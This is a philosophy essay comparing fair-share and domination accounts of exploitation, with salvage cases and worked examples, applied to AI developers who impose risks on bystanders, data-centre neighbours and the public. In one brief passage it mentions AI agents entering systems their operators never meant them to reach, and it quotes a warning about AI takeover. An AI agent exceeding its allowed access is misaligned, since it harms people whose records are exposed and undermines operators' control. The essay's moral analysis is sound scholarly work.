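# Domination, Vulnerability and Structural Accounts of Exploitation, and AI Developers' Power over the People They Expose to Risk

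## Exploitation, domination and who bears the risks of AI

In moral and political philosophy, exploitation means wrongfully taking advantage of someone for one's own benefit. Most philosophers accept something close to this definition but disagree about what makes the advantage-taking wrong. Some point to the outcome, in which the exploiter keeps too much of what the two parties produced together. Others point to the relationship, in which one party holds power over the other and profits from it. Familiar cases such as sweatshops and predatory loans tend to have both features, so they do little to settle the disagreement.

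Artificial intelligence (AI) supplies cases where exploitation and domination could occur separately. Suppose a company decides, without asking anyone outside it, that its next system is worth a small chance of serious harm to strangers. The company builds the system, releases it and makes a fortune. It then pays everyone it put at risk a share of the money that an honest arbitrator would call fair. Is anything still wrong? If so, is it exploitation or a different wrong, as robbery is?

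### Exploitation and the surplus

Vrousalis's survey of the philosophical theories, *Exploitation* (2018), begins with what he regards as a platitude, that A exploits B if and only if A benefits from a social relationship with B by taking advantage of B. A has to gain something, or else A has only tried to exploit B, and the gain has to come from a real interaction between them. A also has to take advantage of B. Theories disagree about this last condition because taking advantage of people is often harmless. For example, nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a hole in the opponent's defence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Exploitation*, 2001).

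Exploitation can leave its victim worse off or better off. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert meets a man selling a bottle of water. If he takes her money and hands her an empty bottle, she is worse off than if they had never met, and philosophers call this harmful exploitation. If he charges her $1,000 for a full bottle, she survives and they both gain, but most people still think he did something wrong. Philosophers have focused mostly on this mutually beneficial kind, because neither fraud nor harm can explain why it would be wrong. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that he left her worse off than a fair deal would have.

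A fair deal here is one that divides the surplus fairly. The surplus is the total gain an arrangement creates after subtracting every party's costs. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $50 for an old television and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price in between makes both better off, and the surplus is $50. At $75, each gets half the surplus. The fair-share account holds that exploitation consists in an unfair division of the surplus, or in an unfair price.

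A fair share can't simply be an equal share, though. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, the water sale creates a surplus of about $1 million, and she keeps 99.9 per cent of it. By the equal-split test, she is exploiting the man who charged her $1,000. Fair-share theorists need another benchmark. Alan Wertheimer, who revived the old idea of a fair price, used the price that an imagined competitive market would set. The law of rescue at sea is a good test of that proposal.

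### Three families of theory

Vrousalis sorts the accounts of wrongful advantage-taking into three families.

The first view locates the wrong in harm, or more broadly in damage to someone's good. Vrousalis thinks it fails, and gives an example. Two people each earn 5 units from a commons. One fences it off and hires the other, who works all day and produces 96 units more than before. The owner does no work but keeps 95 of those units, ending up with 100 while the worker has 6. The worker is not harmed by the ordinary measure, which compares her with how she stood before, because she has gained a unit. Yet the contract looks exploitative, and more so because they could have had 53 each. One could insist that she was harmed relative to the equal split, but then something other than harm has to justify choosing that split as the baseline.

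Theorists in the second family hold that exploitation injures a person's dignity or rights. Some say that the exploiter forces the victim to give without return. Vrousalis objects that taxation forces well-off workers to support disabled people who can't repay them, yet it would be absurd to say that disabled people exploit taxpayers. The fair-share account also belongs to this family, since its defenders see unfair treatment as a failure of respect. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, reports that most accounts trace the wrong of exploitation to unfairness, but argues that they are mistaken.

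In the third family of accounts, exploitation is an injury to freedom. One version, which includes Robert Goodin's theory that exploitation abuses someone's dependence, forbids enriching yourself by using another person's vulnerability. But a surgeon earns a living by treating people with diseased livers, and nobody thinks she exploits them. On Vrousalis's narrower account, the exploiter profits by dominating the other person. He illustrates this domination with the example of someone stuck in a pit. He concludes that "Proposals can be fair and exploitative," which is the point that matters most for the company in the opening example.

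For AI, the main open dispute is between the fair-share account and the freedom-based accounts. Harm theories matter less here because the hard question assumes that the company has compensated the people it exposes to risk, but they become relevant again whenever people bear a risk and get nothing for it.

There is some evidence that ordinary usage ties exploitation to both unequal gains and power. Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *What exploitation is*, asked around 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate short stories about buying and selling mugs, on a scale from 0 (not at all exploitative) to 100. When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority saw no exploitation. Ratings rose when one side gained more and when one side had a monopoly, and combining the two raised them by more than the sum of the separate effects.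 Philosophers gave slightly more weight to power and the public gave slightly more to unequal outcomes, but the two groups mostly agreed, as did people on the left and right, according to Jacobin's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026).

So people seem to see some exploitation in power alone, and a good deal more when the powerful party also takes the larger gain. This is mild support for thinking that fair payment would weaken the complaint against the company without removing it. The survey measures how people apply a word, and could not show that they are right to apply it. The cases also differ, because a mug buyer can walk away and many of the people whom AI developers put at risk cannot.

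### Power over someone, and domination

In Vrousalis's example of power over another person, A owns a well, the law enforces that ownership, and B needs water and has no other source. A then has power over B, and B is vulnerable to A. This is relational vulnerability, in which B lacks something she needs that A can give or withhold. Vulnerability to drought is different because no one causes the drought or can end it.

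Domination is a worse condition, and philosophers use the word in two ways. For Vrousalis, it is a disrespectful use of power, so it requires someone to act. For republicans (the political tradition that goes back to Rome, not the American party), it requires only that someone has power that those under it cannot check. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2019) quotes the standard definition from the philosopher Philip Pettit, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. "Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled. A slaveholder who leaves his slaves alone out of kindness or laziness still dominates them, because he could change his mind tomorrow.

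If the problem is the unchecked capacity, as republicans hold, then an AI company's good behaviour does not solve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) attributes to republicans the view that only outside checks, not self-regulation by the powerful, can reduce domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) extends the republican argument to technology companies, whose power over people can make those people unfree even when the companies do not use it.

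The standard objection is that this counts so many people as dominating others that the charge means little. Any strong man could overpower his neighbour, and a caregiver could always infect a wound she is supposed to clean. A good reply is that domination depends on whether someone could interfere without facing penalties, not just on whether they physically could, and laws against assault and abuse make a large difference to that. So the fact that an AI developer could conceivably hurt people does very little to show that it dominates them. That depends on whether anyone can stop the developer or penalise it afterwards.

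Showing that an AI developer dominates people would not show that it exploits them. A tyrant who gains nothing from his subjects dominates them without exploiting them. To show exploitation, a critic also has to show that the developer benefits from its power over people.

Structural injustice is harder to blame on particular people. The political theorist Iris Marion Young used the term for social processes that put large groups of people under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. The review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* stresses that, on her view, often no particular person has done anything notably wrong, because many people act within accepted norms and their actions combine to cause harm. Vrousalis's three families don't cover this, because his survey sets aside the structural form of exploitation to focus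 on what makes exploitation wrong. Young's theory will matter for a Memphis neighbourhood beside an AI data centre, where it is not obvious that a single company's choices explain the burden.

### The people AI development exposes to risk

Imposing a risk on someone means raising the chance that something bad happens to them. "The exposed" are the people who bear a risk that AI development creates, whether or not they use AI.

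Some people exposed to the risks of AI are bystanders to tests. A pedestrian in a city where developers test driverless cars has signed no agreement and may not know about the tests.

Others live near data centres, the warehouses of computers on which developers train and run their models. Electricity demand from data centres rose 17 per cent worldwide in 2025, while overall demand rose 3 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Daly (2026) in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*. In the United States, the pressure on electricity bills and local water supplies has become a political issue. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, an opinion piece in The Business Times written after the midterm elections of November 2026, treats the issue as the most visible part of a wider public feeling of having lost control.

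A third group consists of people whose records AI agents can reach. An agent is an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, and it may get into systems its operator never meant it to enter. The breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, shows how this can affect patients who have no dealings with the developer.

Finally, if the catastrophic risks are real, everyone bears them. Experts disagree widely about how likely they are, and their estimates are uncertain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgments of 272 experts. One anonymous participant, thinking of humans gradually losing influence over their own affairs, put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if AI development continues as usual and 5 per cent with pragmatic safeguards. That is one respondent's estimate, not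 the panel's. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Even if the odds are only a fraction of these estimates, billions of people bear a risk they have not agreed to.

These groups don't fit the textbook picture of exploitation well. Unlike the hiker, who bought the water, the pedestrian has made no deal with the car company, and Vrousalis's formula requires that the exploiter's benefit come from a relationship with the victim. He says that "Robbers rob", and that this alone does not make them exploiters. Perhaps imposing a risk on a stranger is likewise wrong without being exploitation. The best reply is that developers do gain from the people they expose, because they save whatever it would have cost to get those people's permission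 or to make the system safe enough that nobody would refuse.

### The terms developers set

The power to set the terms is the power to decide what others are exposed to and what they get in return. AI developers hold a good deal of it, beginning with the choice of what to build. Daly, citing Stanford University's *2026 AI Index*, notes that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, which leaves universities and governments with little direct say over what exists. In another anonymous comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, about the loss of human autonomy, the commenter reports having raised developers of general-purpose AI from "highly" to "primarily" responsible because they define a system's basic design, objectives and constraints.

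Developers also decide how much risk is acceptable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Politico* in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replied that nobody had elected him to make that choice, and cited polling in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards catch up. The polling shows that a majority wants the decision made differently, but not which risks people would accept for which benefits.

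AI developers also decide when to release their models. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the Business Times piece goes too far in claiming that no other sector lets private companies assess their own products and decide whether they are safe to sell. But carmakers certify their vehicles against safety standards written by a federal regulator, which can order a recall. According to Kornbluh, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Lawyers fill such filings with everything that might go wrong, so the sentence is poor evidence that Anthropic intends to deploy such models, but better evidence that the company would make that decision itself.

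The last term is what everyone else receives. Developers can keep the gains, pay tax on them, or practice benefit-sharing, which means giving part of them to the public or to the people exposed to the risks. The gains are large. Kornbluh puts Anthropic's valuation at its listing at $1.5 trillion and says the listing left hundreds of employees with more than $100 million each.

### Who controls the exposure, and who gets the gains

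Two questions bring out where the accounts disagree in any particular case. Who controls the exposure? And who gets the gains?

Developers rarely have sole control over the risks they impose. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* attacks a leaked draft of a federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. On his reading, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to a single court in Washington, and each order would lapse after 45 days. He says the draft would also strip states of the power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would undo most of the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. Wiblin is campaigning, and his reading is hostile. Still, the fight over the draft only makes sense if some outside checks already exist and could become stronger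 or weaker. Control comes in degrees, so we have to ask in each case whether the people exposed, or someone answerable to them, can refuse the risk, limit it or get redress.

Each party's gain is what it has left after its losses, and bearing a risk is a loss even in years when nothing goes wrong. A household that receives a payment from a data centre's owner may still lose overall if its bills rise by more than the payment, or if the payment does not account for the danger to its water.

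Fair-share theorists and domination theorists both object when developers control people's exposure to risk and keep the gains, and neither has much to object to when the exposed people have real control and get a fair return. They disagree about the company in the opening example, which controls everything but shares the gains fairly. A fair-share theorist will say that the payment resolved any complaint. A republican will answer that the strangers were paid because the company chose to pay them, and that it could have chosen otherwise.

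## A tug, two ships in distress, and a fair share of the gains

An English court decided the case of the *Port Caledonia* and the *Anna* in 1903. As lawyers usually tell it, the two ships were sheltering from bad weather when one dragged its anchors and drifted dangerously close to the other. A tug came up, and its master refused to pass a rope for less than £1,000. With a collision threatening and no other tug available, the ship's master agreed. The court refused to enforce the bargain and awarded the tug £200.

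Wertheimer uses the case in his book *Exploitation* (1996). It is a useful example because the judge thought the tug had taken too much, even though its master told no lies and did not cause the danger. Both sides also gained, since the ship's owners were better off paying £1,000 than losing a ship.

English judges had already reached similar verdicts. In 1876, the Court of Appeal heard the case of a steamer that had struck a rock in the Red Sea with 550 pilgrims on board. Another ship's captain would not carry them to Jeddah for less than £4,000, and the court cut this to £1,800. Lennox-King, in *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard*, finds two conditions for throwing out a bargain in the judges' reasoning. The parties must have bargained on unequal terms, and the sum must be exorbitant. Unequal terms can't be enough by themselves, because almost every captain who accepts a rescue does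 so under pressure, and few owners would send a tug if courts threw out all such bargains.

The remedy is also unusual. Under ordinary contract law, a bargain made under duress does not bind the victim. Swan (2009) explains in *The Restitutionary and Economic Analyses of Salvage Law* that in salvage (the rescue of ships and cargo at sea), the court can keep the bargain and substitute a fair price, raising one that is too low or cutting one that is too high. Judges who do this treat the price as the problem, which is very close to the fair-share account of exploitation.

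### What would a market have charged?

For Wertheimer, the tug's master exploits the ship because he charges more than the competitive market price. The fair price is what "an informed and unpressured seller would receive from an informed and unpressured buyer". Wertheimer argues that at that price, neither side profits from a special weakness in the other's judgment or situation.

If the same harbour had a dozen tugs, they would underbid one another until the price was near what the work costs. That price would not depend on the ship's value or the captain's fear of losing it. Wertheimer avoids the trouble with equal splits by treating this competitive price as the fair one. On his account, the hiker in the desert should pay roughly what water costs to supply, however much she values her life.

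But the imagined market could take two forms. If it consisted of the tugs that happened to be in the harbour that night, they would bid the price down to the cost of an hour's towing, and at that price nobody would keep tugs ready for the next storm. If shipowners instead arranged rescue in advance, they would have to pay for the time tugs spend waiting and for the rescues that fail. Judges in salvage cases set awards closer to this second price. Lennox-King points out that a salvor traditionally earns nothing unless the rescue succeeds and can't normally collect more than the value of what he saves, so judges add a reward on top of his expenses. Legal economists such as Richard Posner explain salvage law as a way of getting an efficient amount of rescue. Swan thinks their model fits the law better than its main rival does, but objects that it ignores the reasons the judges gave, which were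 about justice and public policy.

So people can work out a fair price even where no market exists on the spot, and shipping does this routinely. Under the standard salvage contract, Lloyd's Open Form, the captain and the salvor agree to the rescue at once and leave an arbitrator in London to set the payment afterwards. Arbitrators can compare a long history of rescues, which helps them do this.

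### Valdman and Arneson

Mikhail Valdman adds a condition about the victim, defining wrongful exploitation as extracting excessive benefits from someone who cannot reasonably refuse. This handles a case that the market standard alone seems to get wrong, in which a rich collector pays ten times the going rate for a stamp he wants. He pays far more than the market price, but he could have gone home without the stamp, so he isn't exploited on Valdman's account. The captain in the harbour had no such option. Bystanders to AI development, such as pedestrians, have even less choice, because nobody makes them an offer that they could refuse. The benefit must still be excessive, which is why Ferguson counts Valdman among the fairness theorists.

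Richard Arneson also locates the wrong in unfair division, and he has defended that view against Vrousalis's claim that exploitation is domination. He doesn't think exploitation has to be intentional. Few AI developers set out to take advantage of pedestrians or patients, so if exploitation required intent, nearly all of them would avoid the charge. A theory based on fair division is also less restricted than Wertheimer's. For instance, it could hold that the worse-off party should get more of the surplus than any market would give them.

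### A worked example

Suppose a developer gains 300 by releasing a system, and the release gives a group of strangers a 1 in 100 chance of losing 10,000 between them. Their expected loss is 100, so the surplus is 300 − 100 = 200. If the developer pays them *p*, it keeps 300 − *p* and their expected net gain is *p* − 100.

| Payment | Developer ends with | The exposed end with | What the payment does |
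| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | −100 | Leaves them worse off than if the developer had let them alone |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | Covers the loss and gives them none of the surplus |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | Splits the surplus equally |
| 300 | 0 | 200 | Gives them all of the surplus |

An equal split is not always fair, as the hiker's case showed, but it can stand in here for whatever the right division is. On the fair-share account, a payment of 200 leaves no exploitation, even though nobody asked the strangers for permission. They might still complain that they had a right not to be put in danger without their permission, but a fair-share theorist won't call that exploitation.

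Now suppose the developer pays 150. The strangers come out 50 ahead, though they get only a quarter of the surplus. If the developer would have done nothing wrong by never building the system, and its offer leaves them better off than that, how can the offer be wrong? Philosophers call this the nonworseness problem, or the paradox of exploitation, and it is a problem for every theory on which a deal can be wrong even though both sides gain. Here it arises only for payments above 100. A developer that pays less than that, or nothing, leaves people worse off than if it had never built the system, so it can't defend itself this way.

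### The price of a risk that nobody sells

In practice, Wertheimer would have to take the figure of 200 from the competitive price, but there is no market in permission to expose strangers to a new AI system.

It isn't obvious who should be competing in the imagined market. If many developers needed the permission of one small town, they would bid the price up towards 300. If many towns wanted the same developer's payment, they would undercut each other until the price was barely above 100. Both markets are competitive, but nearly all the surplus goes to the town in the first and to the developer in the second. With the tug, we know to imagine more tugs, because towing is a trade and the shortage that night was an accident, but there is no usual market for AI risk to tell us which side should have more competitors.

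The problem is worse if a risk falls on everyone at once. The developer would need each person's permission, and if you refused, nobody else could sell it in your place. Each person could then hold out for almost the whole surplus, unlike a seller in a competitive market.

Economists can estimate a price for danger from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. If workers ask for another $1,000 a year to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 such workers receive $10 million between them for each expected death. This gives a rough price for the loss, the 100 in the example, but doesn't settle how to divide the surplus. It probably understates the loss, since people who take dangerous jobs tend to mind danger less or need the money more, and they can quit.

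Now suppose the true chance of the disaster is 1 in 20. The expected loss is then 500, the surplus is −200, and no payment can leave both sides better off. There is therefore no fair price, and the developer should not release the system. So the likelihood of the disaster has to be settled before anyone can ask whether 200 is a fair share, and the developer usually knows most about that likelihood.

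Wertheimer's requirement that both sides be informed is meant to help here. Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, doubts that fairness always requires it, since people who invest in gathering information may deserve a return on it. It also doesn't seem unfair to charge someone the normal price for an apple when he is hungrier than usual because he skipped breakfast. Both points are reasonable in cases like these, but it would be strange to extend them to a company that profits because it understands a danger better than the people exposed to it.

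Ferguson suggests a more charitable reading, on which the fair price is the price in a just market. That price depends on what each side was entitled to beforehand. If the strangers have a right not to be put at risk, the developer has to buy their permission, and the price lies somewhere between 100 and 300. If the developer has a right to impose the risk, the strangers have to pay it to stop. They would offer at most 100 and the developer would want at least 300, so the release would go ahead without payment and without exploitation. Most people would reject the second starting point for a deadly risk, though they accept something like it for ordinary driving. Either way, the fair-share account depends on a theory of people's rights over risk, which it can't supply itself.

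### Is everyone an exploiter?

The account also seems to find exploitation nearly everywhere. Ferguson's example is his bus ticket, which costs $5 whether or not it is raining or he has a class to teach. The ride's value to him changes from day to day, so the fair price should change too. Since the fare stays the same, most of his rides are unfair, sometimes to him and sometimes to the bus company. If exploitation is just unfair division, then he sometimes exploits the company and the company sometimes exploits him.

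Ferguson accepts that a wrong can be common, but thinks the bus ride has a further problem. Nobody can tell which side got too much, so we can't identify an exploiter to blame. He therefore adds a condition about what the exploiter knows. On this account, A exploits B if and only if A gains unfairly from B, and A either believes that these gains wrong B or is culpably unaware that they do. Someone who opens a shop for strategic reasons, knowing that the wages will be unfair, meets the condition even if low wages were never the aim. Deliberately avoiding the evidence is usually culpable ignorance, so it usually meets the condition too.

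Salvage judges use a simpler test and step in only when the price is exorbitant. Ferguson doubts that the size of the price separates these cases from ordinary sales, because a seller who raises prices in an emergency may not take a larger share of the surplus than ordinary sellers do. That seems right by that measure. But if we compare prices with the normal market price, as Wertheimer would, a $1,000 bottle of water is easy to distinguish from a bus ticket.

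The pervasiveness objection has less force for AI than for bus companies. When a developer keeps 300 and strangers lose 100, the developer has clearly gained at their expense. This is less clear when the strangers also use the product. A company might conclude, after honest and careful work, that cheap AI services benefit people more than the risk harms them. If the company is mistaken, the division is still unfair on Ferguson's account, but the company has not exploited anyone.

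### Consent and the grounding problem

In the 2020 paper, unfair division was still half of what made exploitation wrong. In 2024, Ferguson argued in *Exploitation's grounding problem* that an unfair division doesn't wrong someone who has validly consented to it.

On this argument, unfair division is wrong unless something cancels the wrong, and consent can do so. Consent turns an assault into a boxing match and theft into borrowing. Ferguson had an old smartwatch worth about $75 and considered selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. He was entitled to give it away or to sell it for $75, so it seems he should also be able to agree to a price in between. People also validly agree to deals that make them worse off, such as buying lottery tickets, so it would be odd if they could not consent to an unfair deal that benefits them.

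Unfairness then matters only where something has invalidated the consent, such as fraud, pressure that prevents clear thinking, or coercion. Ferguson defines coercion as getting someone to do something by threatening to act impermissibly. If a tug's master has a duty to help a ship in danger, he coerces its captain by threatening to leave. On this view, the threat is the main wrong in the tug case, and the unfair price is its result. An employer usually has no duty to hire anyone, so a sweatshop worker who understands the terms and prefers the job to the alternatives may have consented validly. If so, paying her a low wage does not wrong her. Critics could say that employers do have a duty to hire, but then an employer who hires nobody would act worse than one who pays badly.

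Lawyers have the same disagreement. As Lennox-King describes it, courts applying contract law look at how the parties reached agreement and treat the terms mainly as evidence of that, while courts applying salvage law also consider whether the sum was fair. Lennox-King wants salvage law to move some way towards contract law, and Ferguson's argument would move moral philosophy in the same direction.

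A fairness theorist can reply that the objection does not apply to many of the people AI puts at risk, because they have not consented to anything. Users who accept a company's terms without reading them have perhaps consented a little. Ferguson allows that consent comes in degrees, and prefers to say that it cancels unfairness only above some threshold, which he leaves open. He also distinguishes harm to outsiders from unfairness between the parties to a deal, which gives critics another reason to doubt that a car company can exploit a pedestrian it has made no deal with.

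Another reply is that people can't waive some claims to fair treatment, just as workers can't waive a minimum wage. Ferguson answers that if a worker's interests are strong enough to give her a right to a fair wage, they should also give her a right to be hired, since being turned away is worse for her than low pay. This doesn't seem decisive. If workers could waive the right to a fair wage, employers could make waiving it a condition of the job, and a worker can have an interest in being protected from that without having a right to the job.

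The most important reply for AI is to count unfair procedure as a kind of unfairness. Fraud and threats are unfair ways to reach an agreement, so a theorist could accept everything Ferguson says about consent and still hold that unfairness is what makes exploitation wrong. Wertheimer's account partly does this already, since his fair price assumes informed and unpressured parties. But this reply gives up the verdict in the worked example, because a developer that pays 200 without asking anyone may have taken unfair advantage of people even though it divided the gains fairly. A theorist who wants to keep the verdict has to judge only how the gains are divided, and then needs another answer to Ferguson about everyone who did agree.

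## A person in a pit, and exploitation as domination

Fair-share theorists blame the tug's master for the size of his fee. Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, argues that what matters is how he got it. In his main example, Rescuer, a passer-by finds someone at the bottom of a pit and could get her out with little trouble or expense. He offers to do it only if she pays him a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract, and she signs. Vrousalis thinks this is exploitation if anything is.

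Fair-share theorists can agree that Rescuer is a case of exploitation, because the terms are terrible. But the case can't show which feature makes it exploitation, since the passer-by both takes far too much and makes an income from the trapped woman's helplessness.

The woman in the pit is relationally vulnerable to the passer-by, just as the person without water is to the owner of the well. Vrousalis gives three conditions that are together sufficient for relational vulnerability: she lacks something she needs to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it.

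### Two definitions

On Vrousalis's general definition, A exploits B if and only if they stand in a systematic relationship in which A instrumentalizes B's vulnerability to extract a net benefit from B. To instrumentalize a vulnerability is to use it as a means, and a net benefit is a rise in A's overall well-being. B may gain too, and A needn't know that he is exploiting B. Vrousalis gives the example of a buyer who unknowingly exploits a poor man whose only valuable possession is a coat. The buyer mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire and offers very little for the coat, and the man accepts because he needs food.

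Vrousalis doesn't define "systematic", and it is hard to tell which encounters the word excludes. Rescuing someone from the pit in exchange for a sweatshop contract creates a lasting relationship, while rescuing them for a single payment of a million euros does not, yet most people would call both offers exploitative. It is also unclear whether the word covers a developer's relationship to strangers it puts at risk once and never meets.

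The general definition is too broad for Vrousalis's main purpose, criticising capitalism. It covers the exploitation of people's gullibility, ignorance and good faith, and nobody can abolish gullibility or should want to abolish good faith. He therefore concentrates on economic vulnerability, which comes from a person's position relative to someone else in the relations of production, meaning who effectively controls labour and the things needed for production.

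On this narrower definition, A economically exploits B if and only if they stand in a systematic relationship in which A instrumentalizes B's economic vulnerability to appropriate B's labour or its fruits. Suppose a worker makes ten chairs and the owner of the workshop keeps six. He has appropriated some of the fruits of her labour, but that alone isn't exploitation, since she might have given them to him. He exploits her only if he gets the chairs by using the fact that he owns a workshop and she doesn't.

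### From exploitation to domination

Vrousalis argues that anyone who economically exploits a person also dominates her. Applied to the workshop, the argument runs as follows:

1. The owner economically exploits the worker, so he uses her economic vulnerability to appropriate her labour.
2. Appropriating her labour brings him a material gain, so he uses her economic vulnerability to enrich himself.
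3. Anyone who uses another person's economic vulnerability to him takes advantage of his power over her.
4. Anyone who uses another person's economic vulnerability to enrich himself treats her disrespectfully.
5. Anyone who takes advantage of his power over another person, in a disrespectful way and within a systematic relationship, dominates her.
6. So the owner dominates the worker.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The claim about power is fairly safe, because Vrousalis defines power as the ability to get someone to do something for a reason she would not otherwise have had. If the worker needs a wage and the owner has the only workshop, the owner has that ability. He needn't threaten her, just as a playground bully profits from his fists when other children do what he wants before he asks. A worker who can go to another employer seems to escape this power, but Vrousalis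 replies that each employer can take advantage of a power that employers hold as a group.

The claim about disrespect is the disputed one, and Vrousalis admits that he can't prove it. He suggests that works such as *Oliver Twist*, Zola's *Germinal* and David Lynch's *The Elephant Man* appal us because some characters treat other people's weakness as a chance to get rich. But the miners in *Germinal* are also miserably paid, so a fair-share theorist can explain the same reaction.

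He also gives a test for disrespect. Roughly, an attitude towards someone is respectful if the reasons behind it could serve as justifications in a conversation where nobody has reason to feel shame or guilt about raising them. If the passer-by had to explain himself to the woman in the pit, he would have to say that he could have pulled her out for free, but noticed that she was desperate. A surgeon has no reason to be ashamed of telling her patient that she charges for operations because that is how she earns a living.

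The test gives the right answer in the easy cases. But a shameless man would feel no embarrassment, so the test has to depend on whether he has reason to feel it, and a fair-share theorist will say that he has reason because of the price he charges. To show that domination matters by itself, Vrousalis needs a case in which nobody has grounds to complain about the division of gains but the arrangement is still shameful.

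### Ant and Grasshopper

Ant works all summer while Grasshopper sings. In winter Grasshopper needs shelter, and Ant could provide it without making himself worse off. He can do nothing, offer shelter for free, or offer it on condition that Grasshopper signs a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis (2019) retells the story in *How exploiters dominate* with slightly different payoffs.

| What Ant does | 2013 payoffs | 2019 payoffs |
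| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Sweatshop contract | 12, 2 | 11, 1 |
| Free shelter | 10, 3 | 10, 2 |

Vrousalis thinks it plausible that Ant has a duty to help Grasshopper, but says we needn't decide that. If Ant does help, offering the sweatshop contract is morally worse than offering free shelter, in part because it exploits Grasshopper.

The argument is aimed at John Roemer and G. A. Cohen, two leading analytical Marxists (a school that restated Marx's ideas using modern philosophy and economics). They traced exploitation to exchange between people whose holdings are unjustly unequal. On their view of justice, an inequality is just if it reflects people's own choices. Grasshopper chose to sing, so his poverty is not unjust, and if the contract still exploits him, exploitation can occur without an unjust distribution. The person in the pit could also be there because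 of her own choices. Vrousalis suggests that she might have declined cheap insurance against falling in, or that the pit might be a giant ice cream cone whose contents she has eaten.

This works well against Roemer and Cohen but doesn't affect Wertheimer's account, because his fair price doesn't depend on how Grasshopper came to be homeless. For Wertheimer, the fair price is what shelter would cost if many ants had room to spare. Since sheltering Grasshopper costs Ant nothing, competition would push that price close to zero. Ant is therefore overcharging, and Wertheimer can call him an exploiter without mentioning domination.

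An equal-split theorist has more trouble. In the 2013 version, the contract creates a surplus of 3 compared with doing nothing, and Ant takes 2 of it. In the 2019 version, the surplus is 2 and each of them gets 1. Vrousalis doesn't comment on the change, but it makes the later version a better test of the equal-split view, because the sweatshop still looks worse than free shelter even though the gains are equal.

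Roemer's example of Friday and Robinson has the same feature. Robinson has more capital than Friday. Working alone, Robinson needs eight hours a day to meet his needs and Friday needs sixteen. When they trade freely, Robinson works four hours and Friday twelve. Each saves four hours, so by that measure they share the gains from trade equally. Roemer and Vrousalis both think Robinson exploits Friday, but they disagree about why. Roemer thinks so because, if Friday had his share of the capital, he would not have to work for Robinson. Vrousalis thinks so because Robinson uses his wealth as leverage to get Friday's work. A fair-share theorist can still reply that equal gains are not fair when one party starts out so much poorer, as Arneson probably would.

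In his survey, Vrousalis also criticizes Wertheimer's market test. He imagines a society in which women are plentiful and men are scarce. The women work long hours raising babies for pay, while the men do little work for high salaries. Every market is competitive, so the prices are fair by Wertheimer's test, but the men seem to exploit the women. This is a good objection to using market prices as the standard, but it doesn't apply to fair-share theorists who use another standard and think the women deserve more.

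To refute all of them, Vrousalis needs a case whose terms are fair by any standard. He says such cases exist, for instance when someone can't afford even the fair price and the deal leaves her at the other party's mercy. Suppose the rescue costs the passer-by €300 and he asks for exactly that. The woman has no money, so he pulls her out on condition that she works off the debt for him at a normal wage. Many people would accept this arrangement, but they would object if the contract also let him decide where she sleeps and whether she may leave, even though the price and the wage are the same. A fair-share theorist could reply that she should be paid more for her lost freedom, but that seems to misunderstand the objection, since extra pay would not make it acceptable to lock her in.

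### A fair start

In a second line of defence, Roemer distinguished two kinds of domination, one that enforces property in the means of production and another inside the workplace, where bosses give orders. He thought an interest in the first kind was really an interest in unequal ownership. Vrousalis replies with the Slavery Contract, in which identical twins with equal bargaining positions freely agree to toss a fair coin, and the loser becomes the winner's slave for life. One twin then dominates the other, although they started as equals and both agreed to the toss.

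Ferguson's argument about consent is weakest here, because few people think consent can make slavery acceptable. Perhaps nobody can sell that much of their freedom, in which case the contract was void from the start. Either way, the fairness of the coin toss doesn't answer the slave's complaint. Someone who defends a dangerous AI system by saying everyone had the same odds of benefiting or suffering would face the same difficulty if the losers ended up under someone else's control.

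### Arneson's objections

Arneson gives several cases meant to show that exploitation has little to do with domination. In one, the only surgeon in a remote region diagnoses a cancer that will kill the patient without an operation. The patient would give everything he owns for the operation, but she charges him a modest price that is better than fair. She profits from his weakness but doesn't exploit him.

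Vrousalis (2016), in *Exploitation as Domination*, a reply to Arneson, separates his view from that of Allen Wood, who holds that using someone's vulnerability for gain is enough for exploitation. He explains the difference in the 2019 paper. A powerful person dominates someone by getting her to treat his power as her reason for acting. A highwayman's victim hands over her purse because he has a gun. When things go well, a patient takes her medicine because it will make her healthy, which would be a good reason whoever the doctor was. Vrousalis says he would need to know more about Arneson's surgeon before clearing her. That is oddly cautious, because if the patient has the operation to get rid of his cancer and pays a fair price, the surgeon seems to pass his test.

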